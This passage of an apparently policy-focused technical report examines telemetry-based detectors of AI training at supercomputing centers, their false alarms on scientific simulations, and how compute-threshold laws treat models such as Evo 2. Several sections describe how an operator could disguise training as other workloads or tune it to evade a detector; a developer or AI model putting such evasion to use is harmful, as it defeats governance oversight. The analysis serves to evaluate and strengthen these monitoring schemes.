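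Molecular dynamics steps are much too fast, but other parts of the program may not be. If the LAMMPS job wrote output every 100 steps, it would do so every 0.7 seconds. *GROMACS Unplugged* (Afzal, Kahler and colleagues, 2025) used GROMACS with a search for neighboring atoms every 20 steps. At the speed that Cielo and colleagues measured, a simulation of 13 to 40 million atoms with this setting would repeat the search every 0.67 to 2 seconds. One of the GROMACS test cases also writes output unusually often. It is unknown whether writing output or searching for neighbors changes the power enough for a building meter to detect.

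Climate models could also take time steps at a rate in or near the band. The example in the section on network traffic takes a step every 0.6 seconds, or 1.67 hertz, just inside the tracker's search range. That figure is a calculation from assumed settings, and a test would need timings from real runs.

The number of nodes matters as much as the choice of code. If AthenaK's largest problem ran on 16 nodes with no loss of efficiency, its 25-second step would shrink to about 1.5 seconds. Under the same assumption, OpenGadget3's step would take one second on 72 nodes. Real programs lose some efficiency on more nodes, but a scientist who requests more nodes to finish sooner could still move a job into the training band without changing the code.

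To cause a false alarm, a job must have a cycle of the right length, its power must change noticeably within each cycle, and its nodes must change together. Many simulations synchronize at each time step, but programmers try to overlap communication with computation, which would smooth the signal. The job must also account for enough of the building's power. In the control test, all three rules still caught a training run that made up half the load, so a simulation might not have to fill the whole center to trigger them.

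Cycles slower or faster than the band can sometimes appear in it too. An abrupt change every five seconds has a frequency of 0.2 hertz, but it also produces weaker signals at multiples of that frequency, such as 0.6 and 1 hertz. Faster cycles can appear in the band if the meter takes too few readings. For example, a simulation with 2.8 steps a second, measured twice a second, would appear to repeat at 0.8 hertz. Filtering out fast changes before the meter takes its readings prevents this error. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that a meter with this filter would need at least 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range.

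They also suggest setting the alarm threshold from recordings made at the same site when no training was running, which would account for the local simulations. But if more than 1 percent of those recordings contained a strong once-a-second cycle, keeping the false-alarm rate to 1 percent would require a threshold too high for some of them to trigger. The detector could then miss training runs with equally strong signals.

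Another suggestion is to keep a list of known hardware frequencies, as physicists do when they search for gravitational waves. This could work for a power controller with a stable frequency. It would work less well for simulations, because their frequencies change with the size of the problem and the number of nodes. An operator who knew the list could also adjust a training run to match one of its frequencies.

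## Training scientific models: detected correctly, but is it covered?

When a research center trains a neural network on weather records, proteins or genomes, a detector that flags the work as AI training is correct, so better sensors would not remove the flag. Whether the flag matters depends on whether the rule covers the model.

This question mostly concerns scientific foundation models, large networks that researchers train on scientific data and reuse for many tasks. Physics-informed networks are far too small to reach any compute threshold, but some scientific foundation models take as much computation to train as well-known language models.

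### The same steps on different data

The largest biological model with published details is Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, a research organization in California. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe its training in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. The model learns to predict the next base in a stretch of DNA, just as a language model learns to predict the next token of text. A base is one of four chemical units, usually written A, C, G and T. Other scientific models learn other tasks. A weather model might predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead, and a protein model might fill in hidden parts of a sequence. All of these models are trained with forward passes, backward passes and optimizer updates.

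The rest of Evo 2's training would also be familiar to a developer of language models:

- Each update used a batch of 16.8 million tokens and AdamW, a common optimizer for language models.
- The team combined data and tensor parallelism with context parallelism, which divides long sequences among chips.
- They used ZeRO-3, a method of storing only part of the model on each chip.
- The chips did much of the matrix multiplication with 8-bit floating-point numbers.
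- The software included parts of DeepSpeed and GPT-NeoX, two packages for training large models.

The chips multiply matrices whether the numbers in them represent words or DNA bases. A monitor therefore cannot reliably tell from power, memory and network signals what subject a model is being trained on.

Evo 2 has an unusual architecture. Most of its layers are convolutions, which combine information from different positions in a sequence, and the rest use attention, as transformers do. With a million tokens of context, it trained up to three times as fast as an optimized transformer of the same size. A detector might pick up this difference in timing, but that would identify only the architecture, which a developer could also train on text.

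Vocabulary size is a similarly weak clue. A DNA model needs only a few symbols, so its final layer can be much smaller than a typical language model's. But some language models process text one byte at a time and also have small final layers. Evo 2 processes bytes too, and its later training data included species names in ordinary letters, so its input format could handle English without modification.

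### Counting the operations

The usual estimate for language models also works for most scientific models that read sequences:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For Evo 2, this gives 6 × 40.3 billion × 9.3 trillion, or about 2.25 × 10^24, which matches the published figure. An inspector could check the number of tokens against the training log. The main phase had about 516,000 updates of 16.8 million tokens each, or 8.7 trillion tokens. A later phase, which taught the model to handle longer sequences, added 600 billion. Brixi and colleagues also give separate lengths for two stages of the main phase, which add up to 7.7 trillion tokens. Using that number would lower the total compute to 2.0 × 10^24, which would not change whether Evo 2 crosses any of the thresholds discussed here.

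The formula is approximate. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses it for models of molecules and cautions that the actual computation depends on the implementation. It also leaves out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, though other estimates include them.

A model's exact parameter count matters when its training compute is close to a threshold. The smaller version of Evo 2 is called 7B, and training 7 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens would take 1.01 × 10^23 operations. But *C3P* (2026), a study of models for bacterial genes, points out that it actually has 6.5 billion parameters. That lowers the total to 9.4 × 10^22, which is below a threshold of 10^23.

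*C3P* also adds 8 × 10^18 operations for running an existing protein model over 26 million proteins to prepare its training data. This was inference, and the amount is tiny, but a rule should specify whether such preparation counts, because some developers use large models to generate or filter much of their training data.

The table compares biological models with three language models. The figure for Qwen3-8B comes from *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data. The figures for the smaller versions of Evo 2 come from the formula, and the rest come from Brixi and colleagues.

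| Model | Data | Parameters | Tokens | Training operations |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Evo 2 40B | Genomes | 40.3 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.25 × 10^24 |
| ESM3 | Proteins | 98 billion | 771 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 |
| xTrimo | Proteins | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^23 |
| Evo 2 7B | Genomes | 6.5 billion | 2.4 trillion | 9.4 × 10^22 |
| Evo 1 | Microbial genomes | 7 billion | 300 billion | 1.26 × 10^22 |
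| Evo 2 1B | Genomes | 1.1 billion | 1 trillion | 6.6 × 10^21 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Mostly text | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.64 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Mostly text | 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | 3.28 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mostly text | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 |

Evo 2 falls between two language models, so the amount of computation does not indicate a model's subject either. ESM3's total is more than twice what the formula gives for 771 billion tokens, probably because that figure counts each token once, although the model trained on much of the data repeatedly. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* puts Evo 2's computation at about 150 times that of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. That implies roughly 1.5 × 10^22 operations for AlphaFold.

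Weather models don't have a natural token, so an estimate of their training compute depends on how the program divides up the map. A global grid with a point every quarter of a degree has about a million points. If each token is a patch of 4 × 4 points, one snapshot has about 65,000 tokens, and 40 years of hourly snapshots have about 23 billion. A model with a billion parameters that goes through this data 100 times needs about 1.4 × 10^22 operations. A model with ten times as many parameters would need more than 10^23. A supercomputer that trained at 10^18 operations a second would reach 10^23 operations in about 28 hours, but would need more than three years to reach 10^26.

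### Estimating the total from telemetry

A regulator with only telemetry does not know how many parameters or tokens were involved, and has to estimate training compute from chips and hours, which can greatly overstate it. NVIDIA reports that the largest Evo 2 model trained on 2,048 of its H100s, and Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* gives the duration as several months.

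If training took three months, each chip averaged about 1.4 × 10^14 operations a second, while an H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is 9.9 × 10^14. A regulator who assumed that every chip ran at its peak would calculate 1.6 × 10^25 operations, seven times too many and enough to exceed a threshold of 10^25. Some of those months may have gone to pauses and test runs, but a regulator counting chip-hours would have difficulty separating them from the main run. Estimates from telemetry should therefore be ranges, and a regulator should check the developer's training records when a run is flagged near a threshold.

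### Current laws and bills

Most current rules combine a number of operations with a description of the model. The table applies them to Evo 2.

| Rule | Threshold | Models in scope | Status | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Any subject | Ended January 2025 | Above the biological threshold |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | 10^23 as a guide | Models with broad abilities that generate language, or images or video from text | In force | Probably outside |
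| EU rules for systemic risk | 10^25 | General-purpose models | In force | Outside |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | 10^26 | Foundation models | Enacted | Too small |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Foundation models | Bill in Congress | Too small |

The executive order set a lower threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Three of the six biological models in the earlier table exceed it. This threshold is the clearest example of a rule that subjected models to more scrutiny because of their scientific subject.

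The European Union generally takes the opposite approach. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model trained with more than 10^23 operations normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. But specialized models, such as those for weather forecasting, fall outside the definition if they lack broad abilities, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission raised the threshold from 10^22 in its draft, and that a model below 10^23 can still be general-purpose if it is versatile enough.

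Excluding Evo 2 seems the better reading, because its tasks all concern biological sequences and DNA isn't language in the ordinary sense. Someone could argue that it belongs in scope, since it produces strings of letters and Brixi and colleagues emphasize its generality: one model predicts the effects of mutations, identifies essential genes and writes new genomes. The answer is not certain, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the guidelines are not legally binding and that each model needs its own assessment.

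The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. A weather model above that threshold would not have those duties if it were not general-purpose.

State laws in the US also depend on how general a model is. The statute in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. Training must also use more than 10^26 operations. Evo 2 would need about 44 times as much computation to reach that amount, so whether genomes from all forms of life are a "broad data set" does not matter yet, though it could for a much larger successor.

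New York's RAISE Act sets the same threshold for foundation models and exempts universities doing academic research (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). It takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois also uses the threshold (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, may be the more immediate issue for a scientific laboratory. California's computing total includes the original training run as well as later modifications, so a laboratory that adapts a very large language model to chemistry could end up with a covered model after a small training run of its own. The laboratory's telemetry would show only the small run.

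The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) repeats California's three conditions. In the introduced text, the threshold appears as 10 × 26, presumably a typesetting error for 10^26. The bill would let the Commerce Department raise this threshold but not lower it, so officials could not add a lower one for biology by regulation. The bill went to two House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

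### Lower limits in treaty proposals

Scientific models are much more likely to fall under the limits in proposed treaties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists several thresholds. Judged only by training operations, the six biological models would compare with them as follows:

- 10^21, from Miotti and Wasil: all six exceed it.
- 10^23, from Bilge: three exceed it.
- 10^24, from Trager and colleagues: two exceed it.
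- 10^25, from the campaign group PauseAI: none exceeds it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. It defines a training run as any process that optimizes an AI's parameters, whatever the subject. Operations on 8-bit numbers count in full, so low precision would not reduce Evo 2's total operation count.

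Under these limits, the treaty would prohibit a new run the size of Evo 2 40B or ESM3. It would require approval for one the size of xTrimo, Evo 2 7B, Evo 1 or, on the rough estimate above, AlphaFold. Only a run the size of Evo 2 1B would be free of oversight.

The draft also limits further training of models that existed before the treaty to 10^23 operations. The phase that taught Evo 2 to handle longer sequences took about 1.5 × 10^23, so researchers could not repeat even that phase on the existing model. Monitored runs may use only techniques on an approved list, which might exclude a new architecture like Evo 2's. And the draft assumes that any unauthorized development beyond its limits is aimed at creating superintelligence, so researchers who misjudged the size of a genome project could face a serious accusation.

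Scher and colleagues want to preserve safe, specialized uses of AI, and the draft lets the treaty's technical body authorize exceptions for activities such as medical technology. They also acknowledge that their definition of AI may be too broad. Still, the draft would cover a scientific model unless that body granted an exception, whereas the European guidelines exclude specialized models from the start.

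### The dispute over biological models

The case for leaving out scientific models rests on the harms the rules address. California's law lists three: expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; and escape from the developer's control. A weather model is not a plausible source of any of them. Covering it would create work for its developers and the regulator with little benefit to safety. A low threshold would also cover university groups. With 64 accelerators, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a group would reach 10^22 operations in less than five days and 10^23 in about 45 days.

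This argument is weaker for biology, because a model can help someone design a dangerous organism without being able to hold a conversation or write software. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the project's first year, describes a designed 11-gene genome for a virus that infects bacteria and presents it as a step toward larger designs. Such viruses may help treat infections, but the ability to design them is also why some people want biological models covered at lower thresholds than language models.

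Because of the risk, Brixi and colleagues excluded from Evo 2's training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. In their tests, the model predicted the sequences of these viruses poorly, its scores did not correlate with the measured fitness of mutated viral proteins, and the human viral proteins it generated were essentially random. But they caution that further training on a specific task might get around this protection, and they released the model's parameters, so other people can attempt such training.

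These results support oversight of biological models but show the limits of a compute threshold. Removing the viruses made the model less useful for designing pathogens but did not necessarily reduce the computation used to train it. Restoring some of that ability could take relatively little computation. Fine-tuning the 40-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of any kind takes about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, roughly a thousandth of the original training. That run would fall below a threshold of 10^23 operations unless the regulator added it to the original total.

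The type of data is therefore probably a better guide to biological risk than the number of operations. A rule could use a low threshold to decide which biological models to examine more closely, then base any obligations on the model's training data and abilities. Weather models and most other scientific models would not need the lower threshold. But telemetry reveals neither the data nor the abilities, so the regulator would depend almost entirely on other evidence.

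### Evidence beyond telemetry

Baker and colleagues note that much of the work of checking compliance is the same for any AI rule: identifying the models, data and code a developer used, then running the necessary tests on them. For a flagged scientific model, this work leads to four kinds of evidence.

| What the regulator needs to know | Evidence | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Number of operations | Parameter count, batch size and number of updates, compared with chip-hours | Rounded model names, or missing earlier runs |
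| Type of data | Random sample of the tokens used in training | Measuring what is in storage instead of what the model saw |
| Breadth of abilities | Model card, followed by tests of the model | Relying on the developer's description |
| Exposure to hazardous data | Filtering records and tests on the excluded sequences | Later fine-tuning |

A model card is a developer's summary of a model's data, abilities and intended uses. It may be enough evidence when it comes from an established weather center with no reason to hide anything. California requires a similar document that lists a model's intended uses and types of output, but only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so most scientific developers don't have to publish one. If the regulator suspects that a "genome model" is really a language model, the card can't settle the question, because the developer under suspicion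 wrote it.

Training data is stronger evidence, as long as the sample reflects what the model was trained on. Developers often repeat some sources and use little of others. The Evo 2 team, for instance, favored regions in and around genes. Suppose a developer stores equal amounts of DNA and English text but draws 90 percent of the training tokens from the text. A sample of the stored files would suggest an even mixture, although the model is mostly a language model.

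The regulator also needs the exact terms of the rule for models trained on mixed data, because calling a model scientific doesn't determine how the rule classifies it. A model trained on 60 percent DNA and 40 percent English would probably have counted as primarily biological under the US order. In Europe, the same model might be general-purpose because it can write text.

An inspector can test the finished model to see whether the declared data is plausible. Brixi and colleagues confirmed that leaving out the viruses had worked by measuring perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a sequence poorly. An inspector could run the same test on ordinary English sentences. A model trained only on DNA should predict them poorly, so good predictions would show that its training included a substantial amount of text.

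Access is easiest for open models. The Evo 2 team published the training code, data and parameters, so a regulator could answer most of the table's questions without asking for anything confidential. Brixi and colleagues list the largest versions of ESM3 and xTrimo as closed. For models like these, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require developers to provide all training code and data before a monitored run begins. Inspectors could examine the material at the training site, with logged access and safeguards against copying. They could also request saved copies of the model and test them during the run, when a detector is most likely to flag it.

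## What error rates have been measured

Two studies published in 2026 tested training detectors on real chips and included some non-AI work. Rahman and Tajdari found a false-positive rate of about 3 percent, and Gargiulo and Kulp found an overall accuracy of 97 percent. Both figures average over many kinds of work, so neither is an error rate for scientific computing.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
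|---|---|---|
| Signal | Nine chip counters, read once a second | Supply current, read about ten million times a second |
| Hardware | Nine NVIDIA GPU models, with up to eight GPUs in one machine | One NVIDIA H200 |
| Training | 867 runs | 510 recordings |
| Inference | 352 runs | 170 recordings |
| Non-AI work | 185 runs, 65 of them scientific | 250 recordings of 25 workloads |
| Unit scored | 30-second window | Five-second recording |
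| Possible answers | Training or not training | Training, inference or non-AI |
| Result | 98.9% recall, 3.06% false-positive rate | 97% accuracy, average F1 score of 0.955 |

Both detectors are random forests, which combine the votes of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the signal, such as whether average power exceeds a certain value.

### Errors on scientific jobs

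The 65 scientific runs in Rahman and Tajdari's data included Fourier transforms and n-body simulations, which calculate how objects move under the forces between them. The other non-AI runs were 36 of cryptocurrency mining, 36 of rendering or video processing, 34 of idle chips and 14 of other programs. The 3.06 percent rate is a combined figure for all of these runs and inference.

Scientific runs made up only 12 percent of the 537 runs that were not training. If every run contributed the same number of windows, the overall false alarm rate would be consistent with anything from no false alarms on scientific work to false alarms in 25 percent of scientific windows and none elsewhere. The true figure is probably between these extremes, but the overall rate is not enough to narrow it further.

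The runs were also short, averaging less than three minutes each (1,404 runs in about 65 hours). If the scientific runs were of average length, they lasted about three hours altogether. A production simulation can run for days and may write output, save its state or refine its grid at points that a three-minute run never reaches.

The 3.06 percent rate also doesn't measure how many jobs the detector would flag. A new, overlapping window starts every 15 seconds, so an hour-long job has 239 windows. On average, about seven of them would be false alarms, though a few jobs could account for most of the false alarms.

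Gargiulo and Kulp's paper doesn't break down the errors by class, but its overall results limit how many false alarms there could have been. An accuracy of 96.6 percent, the unrounded figure, means about 32 errors in 930 recordings. The F1 score for each class is:

F1 = 2 × correct ÷ (2 × correct + wrongly included + missed)

With 32 errors and a published average score of 0.955, the detector could have mistaken at most about 14 of the 250 non-AI recordings (6 percent) for training, and possibly none. If it mistook none, all 32 errors could have been inference recordings labeled as training. If all 32 had instead been non-AI recordings labeled as training, the average score would have been 0.967, with scores of 0.970 for training, 0.932 for non-AI work and 1 for inference. These limits are approximate because the published results are averages over repeated tests.

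Even a rate near zero would be weak evidence about real simulations, because almost all of the 25 workloads repeat a single operation. A molecular dynamics program alternates between calculating forces, moving atoms and searching for neighbors, and these changes, which a single-operation loop lacks, could resemble the phases of a training step. The 250 recordings also total only 21 minutes.

### Unfamiliar programs and chips

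To get their main result, Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested on every group. They kept all windows from one run in the same group, but different runs of the same program could be in different groups, so the classifier may have been trained on most of the programs it was tested on.

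A research center's users constantly write and modify programs, so a classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar ones matters more. Rahman and Tajdari also tested this by leaving out one ordinary workload at a time, and accuracy on the missing workload averaged 97.6 percent. With only about 90 ordinary workloads, the classifier could have reached that average by making a few errors on each, or by misclassifying two completely and the rest not at all. In the second case, a center whose main simulation code was one of those two would have constant false alarms.

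When the classifier was trained on eight of the nine GPU models and tested on the remaining one, its accuracy was above 99 percent every time. When it was trained on a single consumer GPU, its accuracy on data-center chips often fell below 50 percent. A developer therefore needs recordings from several GPU models, preferably data-center ones. All nine were NVIDIA chips, so the results may not apply to supercomputers with AMD or Intel accelerators.

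The version that Rahman and Tajdari propose for actual monitoring first separates AI from other work and then training from inference, as Gargiulo and Kulp's does. A simulation causes a false alarm only if both stages get it wrong:

false-positive rate for simulations = share that stage one calls AI × share of those that stage two calls training

For example, if stage one misclassified 10 percent of simulations as AI and stage two classified 60 percent of those as training, 6 percent of all simulations would be wrongly flagged as AI training.

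In Rahman and Tajdari's version, stage one relies heavily on memory use and power draw, both of which can be high in a large simulation. Stage two was trained only on examples of AI training and inference, so its accuracy on those jobs gives little indication of how it would classify a climate model that gets past stage one.

Retraining a classifier to catch disguised AI training could make false alarms more common. In one of Rahman and Tajdari's tests, which disguised training as Fourier transforms or cryptocurrency mining, the original classifier caught only 18 to 27 percent of it, while a version retrained on such examples caught all of it. The retrained version might also be more likely to flag genuine Fourier transforms. Retraining has had a similar effect on inference. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, which reached 91 percent accuracy on their recordings. Retraining it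 on disguised training raised the share of prompt-reading windows it flagged from 2.4 to 100 percent. Anyone who retrains a detector on disguised training should measure its false-positive rate on scientific codes again.

### Why a fixed rule fails

A much simpler detector would use arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs per byte it moves to or from memory. It would flag any job whose intensity falls in the range typical of training. Rahman and Tajdari tested this idea on an H100 with 286 configurations of non-training work, and 101 of them (35.3 percent) fell in the training range.

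Matrix multiplication shows why this happens. Suppose a layer with d × d parameters processes T tokens at once. The forward pass takes 2Td² operations and moves at least 2Td + d² numbers: the input, the parameters and the output. With 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each:

arithmetic intensity = 2Td² ÷ [2 × (2Td + d²)] = Td ÷ (2T + d)

For 8,192 tokens and d = 4,096, the arithmetic intensity is about 1,640 operations per byte. The two multiplications in the backward pass use matrices of the same sizes, so training does three times as much arithmetic as the forward pass alone and moves three times as much data, which leaves the intensity unchanged.

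A language model processes many tokens at once when it reads a long prompt, so it has the same intensity as training. When it writes an answer one token at a time, the intensity falls to about 1. In the measurements, prompt reading in 32-bit arithmetic matched training almost exactly, while writing answers remained limited by memory speed. Image classifiers moved into the training range as they processed more images at once.

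All 286 configurations ran inference, so the 35.3 percent is not a false-positive rate for scientific work. Rahman and Tajdari also chose them because they were difficult, and a typical data center would have a different mix of workloads.

Similar arithmetic gives rough intensities for scientific codes. A simple grid simulation that updates each cell from its six neighbors might do eight operations per cell. In 64-bit arithmetic, it must read and write at least 16 bytes per cell, so its intensity is at most 0.5 operations per byte. Multiplying two 64-bit matrices with 4,096 rows and columns gives about 340. A rule based on intensity would therefore probably clear many grid codes but could flag programs dominated by dense linear algebra. It would also miss any training whose intensity fell outside the range.

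### Changes over time

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier calculates 166 features from each window. Most describe the level and spread of the nine signals, such as average power or the range of memory use. Others describe how the signals change:

- **Repetition.** The classifier compares processor use, power and memory use with their values 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds earlier. A signal that repeats every five seconds matches itself closely at 5, 10 and 20.
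- **Memory.** It measures whether memory use is rising or falling, how much it changes in the first 30 seconds, and how soon it levels off.
- **Pauses.** It measures how much of the time the chip is idle and how often it switches between busy and idle.

The counters are read once a second, so they can't properly record a cycle shorter than two seconds. A large model's training step often takes about a second, so the classifier has to use slower patterns or distorted traces of the faster ones.

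Simulations can produce many of the same patterns. One that writes output every five seconds would show the same repetition as a training job with a five-second cycle. If a simulation reserves all its memory at the start, its memory use would level off quickly, as it does in some training programs. The 30-second memory feature can only be measured from the beginning of a job, so a check made partway through a long simulation would miss it.

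Combinations of features matter more than any single feature. On the same data, the random forest reached 98.2 percent accuracy, while logistic regression, which adds up the features with fixed weights, reached 89.8 percent. A scientist therefore can't predict from one or two features whether a simulation will trigger the detector, and has to run it to find out.

Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe can follow individual training steps. Of the detector's 30 features, 22 describe how the signal's strength is spread across frequencies, and the other 8 describe the signal's shape over time, including how often it repeats and how much of the recording is quiet. None depends on the absolute size of the current, so a simulation would not trigger the detector just by drawing a lot of power.

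Gargiulo and Kulp also added a rule to catch brief optimizer updates hidden among inference. It measures the deepest dip in the current:

depth of dip = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average ÷ median current)

The rule changes the label from inference to training if the dip's depth exceeds a threshold of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 and most of the signal in the dip is below 10 kilohertz. The threshold was set so that the rule added no false alarms on existing recordings, but the rule did add some on held-out recordings. A simulation that briefly stops calculating to move data through memory could produce a similar dip, but the rule would relabel it as training only if the classifier had already mistaken it for inference.

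### Earlier classifiers

Researchers were identifying jobs from telemetry well before these two studies, but usually for other purposes. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) released labeled recordings of 3,430 jobs from a cluster with two NVIDIA V100s in each machine. Given one minute of data, the best classifier picked the correct type of neural network from 26 options 93 percent of the time.

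Rahman and Tajdari cite the challenge's results as evidence that AI can be distinguished from other computing, but every labeled job in the challenge was neural-network training, so the results can't provide a false-positive rate. They are more useful for deciding when to record a job. On the first minute of each job, the best accuracy was only 83 percent, perhaps because many programs load and prepare data in similar ways at the start. Simulations also read input before they start calculating, so a detector should probably not judge a job on its first minute alone.

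*Fingerprinting Anomalous Computation with RNN for GPU-accelerated HPC Machines* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for finding people who misuse scientific computers for profit, which is closer to a regulator's goal. The detector, a neural network, distinguished illicit programs from authorized ones with more than 95 percent accuracy on four generations of GPU machines.

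Distinguishing illicit from authorized work is a different task from distinguishing training from simulation, since a scientist may have permission to train a model. If misuse is rare, most of the detector's flags could be errors even at that accuracy.

*Catch Me If You Can* gives the clearest breakdown by program. The study used a single current sensor on a rack of 36 machines without GPUs, and tested ten scientific benchmarks and small applications. Average recall across the ten programs was about 82 percent, but it varied widely. The classifier recognized three programs perfectly, including a simulation of fusion plasma, but found only 3 percent of the recordings of a conjugate gradient program, which uses a method for solving equations that is also common in lattice QCD. When several programs ran at once, mistaken identifications increased more than missed ones.

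In *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues repeated the approach on a single IBM server. Neither study included AI jobs, so the results show that scientific programs differ from one another in power draw, but not whether they differ from AI training.

### Scientific work tested so far

The table lists the scientific or similar work for which these studies provide evidence.

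| Work | Largest scale | Evidence about false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Single operations in a loop, such as Fourier transforms and sorting | One GPU | At most about 6 percent of recordings mistaken for training, estimated from Gargiulo and Kulp's results |
| Short scientific programs, such as n-body simulations | One machine with up to eight GPUs | Only the pooled rate of 3.06 percent per window |
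| Scientific benchmarks and small applications | 36 machines without GPUs | None, because the test had no AI jobs |
| Imitation of a non-AI loop with training's rhythm | Simulated data center | Flagged in every recording by two rules and a random forest |
| Production climate, molecular dynamics or lattice QCD codes | Not tested | None |

The fourth row comes from Kimpson and colleagues' artificial power signals. None of these studies ran a training detector on production climate, molecular dynamics or lattice QCD programs across many machines. None tested one on adjoint codes or complete runs of HPL-MxP either.

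Jain and colleagues' power recordings of LAMMPS, MILC and language-model training could help fill this gap, but Rahman and Tajdari's classifier could not use them directly because it also needs the other eight counters.

Results from one machine may not apply to a large cluster, where a simulation's chips wait for data from one another. These pauses could lower the simulation's average power, making it easier to recognize, or they could add a rhythm that resembles training.

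Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training spread over several GPUs, which they attribute partly to the traffic between GPUs. None of their nine counters measures that traffic, so the classifier must have detected it through its effects on signals such as power and processor use. A simulation split across GPUs could have similar effects. If few of the 65 scientific runs used more than one GPU, the classifier may have learned to associate signs of communication with AI. Running the same simulation on one GPU and then on eight would quickly test this.

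## Building a test set that measures false alarms

Published error rates for training detectors do not cover production scientific codes on many machines, so anyone who needs such a rate will have to measure it. This requires correctly labeled recordings of jobs that scientists actually run. Benchmark suites supply many of the programs, but the tester has to decide how much weight each program gets, how long to record it and what counts as one case. The choice of what counts as one case can alone change the apparent limit on the error rate nearly twentyfold.

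### Collecting the recordings

1. Choose the population. For one center, this is the past year's jobs from the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines. A rule that covers many centers needs lists from several kinds of center.
2. Sample jobs in proportion to accelerator-hours (one accelerator working for one hour). Remove the training jobs, line up the rest so that each takes up space according to its hours, and pick random points along the line.
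3. Add known look-alikes, such as HPL-MxP and seismic inversion, and report their results separately.
4. Run each application at several scales and on several types of chip.
5. Record each job from start to finish, and repeat it on different days.
6. Label each job by the three questions about AI, training and coverage, using its code and settings.

Sampling by hours prevents a rarely used program from counting as much as a center's main climate model. The overall rate is then a weighted sum over applications:

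false-positive rate = Σ (share of non-training hours × share of those hours flagged)

Suppose one application uses 50 percent of the hours and the detector never flags it. A second uses 30 percent, and the detector flags a tenth of those hours. A third uses 20 percent, and the detector flags half of those. The false alarm rate is 0 + 3 + 10 = 13 percent of hours, while a simple average over the three applications would give 20 percent. For a rate per job, the tester should divide each sampled job's weight by its hours, because long jobs are more likely to enter the sample.

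Programs that resemble AI training need separate results because their effect on the overall false-alarm rate depends on how the programs are weighted. A center might run the HPL-MxP benchmark for a few hours a year, so always flagging it would add almost nothing to a false-alarm rate weighted by hours of use. If HPL-MxP were one of ten equally weighted programs, always flagging it would add ten percentage points.

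Adding machines can shorten a simulation's cycle, bringing it closer to the length of a training step. Herten, Achilles and colleagues (2024), in *Application-Driven Exascale*, timed Arbor, which simulates networks of neurons, on machines with four accelerators each. The run took 663 seconds on 4 machines and 250 seconds on 16. If cycles within the program shortened by the same proportion, a 2-second cycle on 4 machines would take about 0.75 seconds on 16.

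Short recordings can miss the part of a job that causes the false alarm. Kimpson applied a signature check to five runs of declared work in which a language model wrote text. The check wrongly flagged the first window of every run and no others, which was 5 of 850 windows, or 0.6 percent. Recordings that began a few seconds later would have shown no errors. His monitor raises an alarm only after three flagged windows out of five, so these errors did not trigger it.

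The false alarm rate can also vary with the day of the recording. The same check flagged 9 percent of windows from an idle chip on one day and 0.1 percent on the day before. In a smaller experiment, Kimpson built the reference from four minutes of one run. A check against that reference wrongly flagged 11 percent of the rest of that run and 29 percent of similar work from other days.

### What existing suites provide

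When computing centers buy a new supercomputer, they assemble benchmark suites so that vendors can show how fast it would run typical work. The suites are therefore a good source of realistic programs. *An HPC Benchmark Survey and Taxonomy for Characterization* (Herten, Pearce and Guimarães, 2025) lists 13 suites and more than 180 benchmarks. The table covers five of these suites, plus MLPerf HPC, a set of benchmarks for training scientific neural networks.

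| Suite | Work that is not training | Training | Main gap for this purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf HPC | None | CosmoFlow (cosmology), DeepCAM (extreme weather) | Cannot produce a false alarm |
| CORAL-2, for Frontier and El Capitan | LAMMPS, QMCPACK, HACC, E3SM and others | Machine-learning benchmarks | Many reduced versions of full codes |
| OLCF-6, for Oak Ridge | LAMMPS, MILC, QMCPACK, M-PSDNS | FORGE, a language model, and a model for neutron experiments | No climate model |
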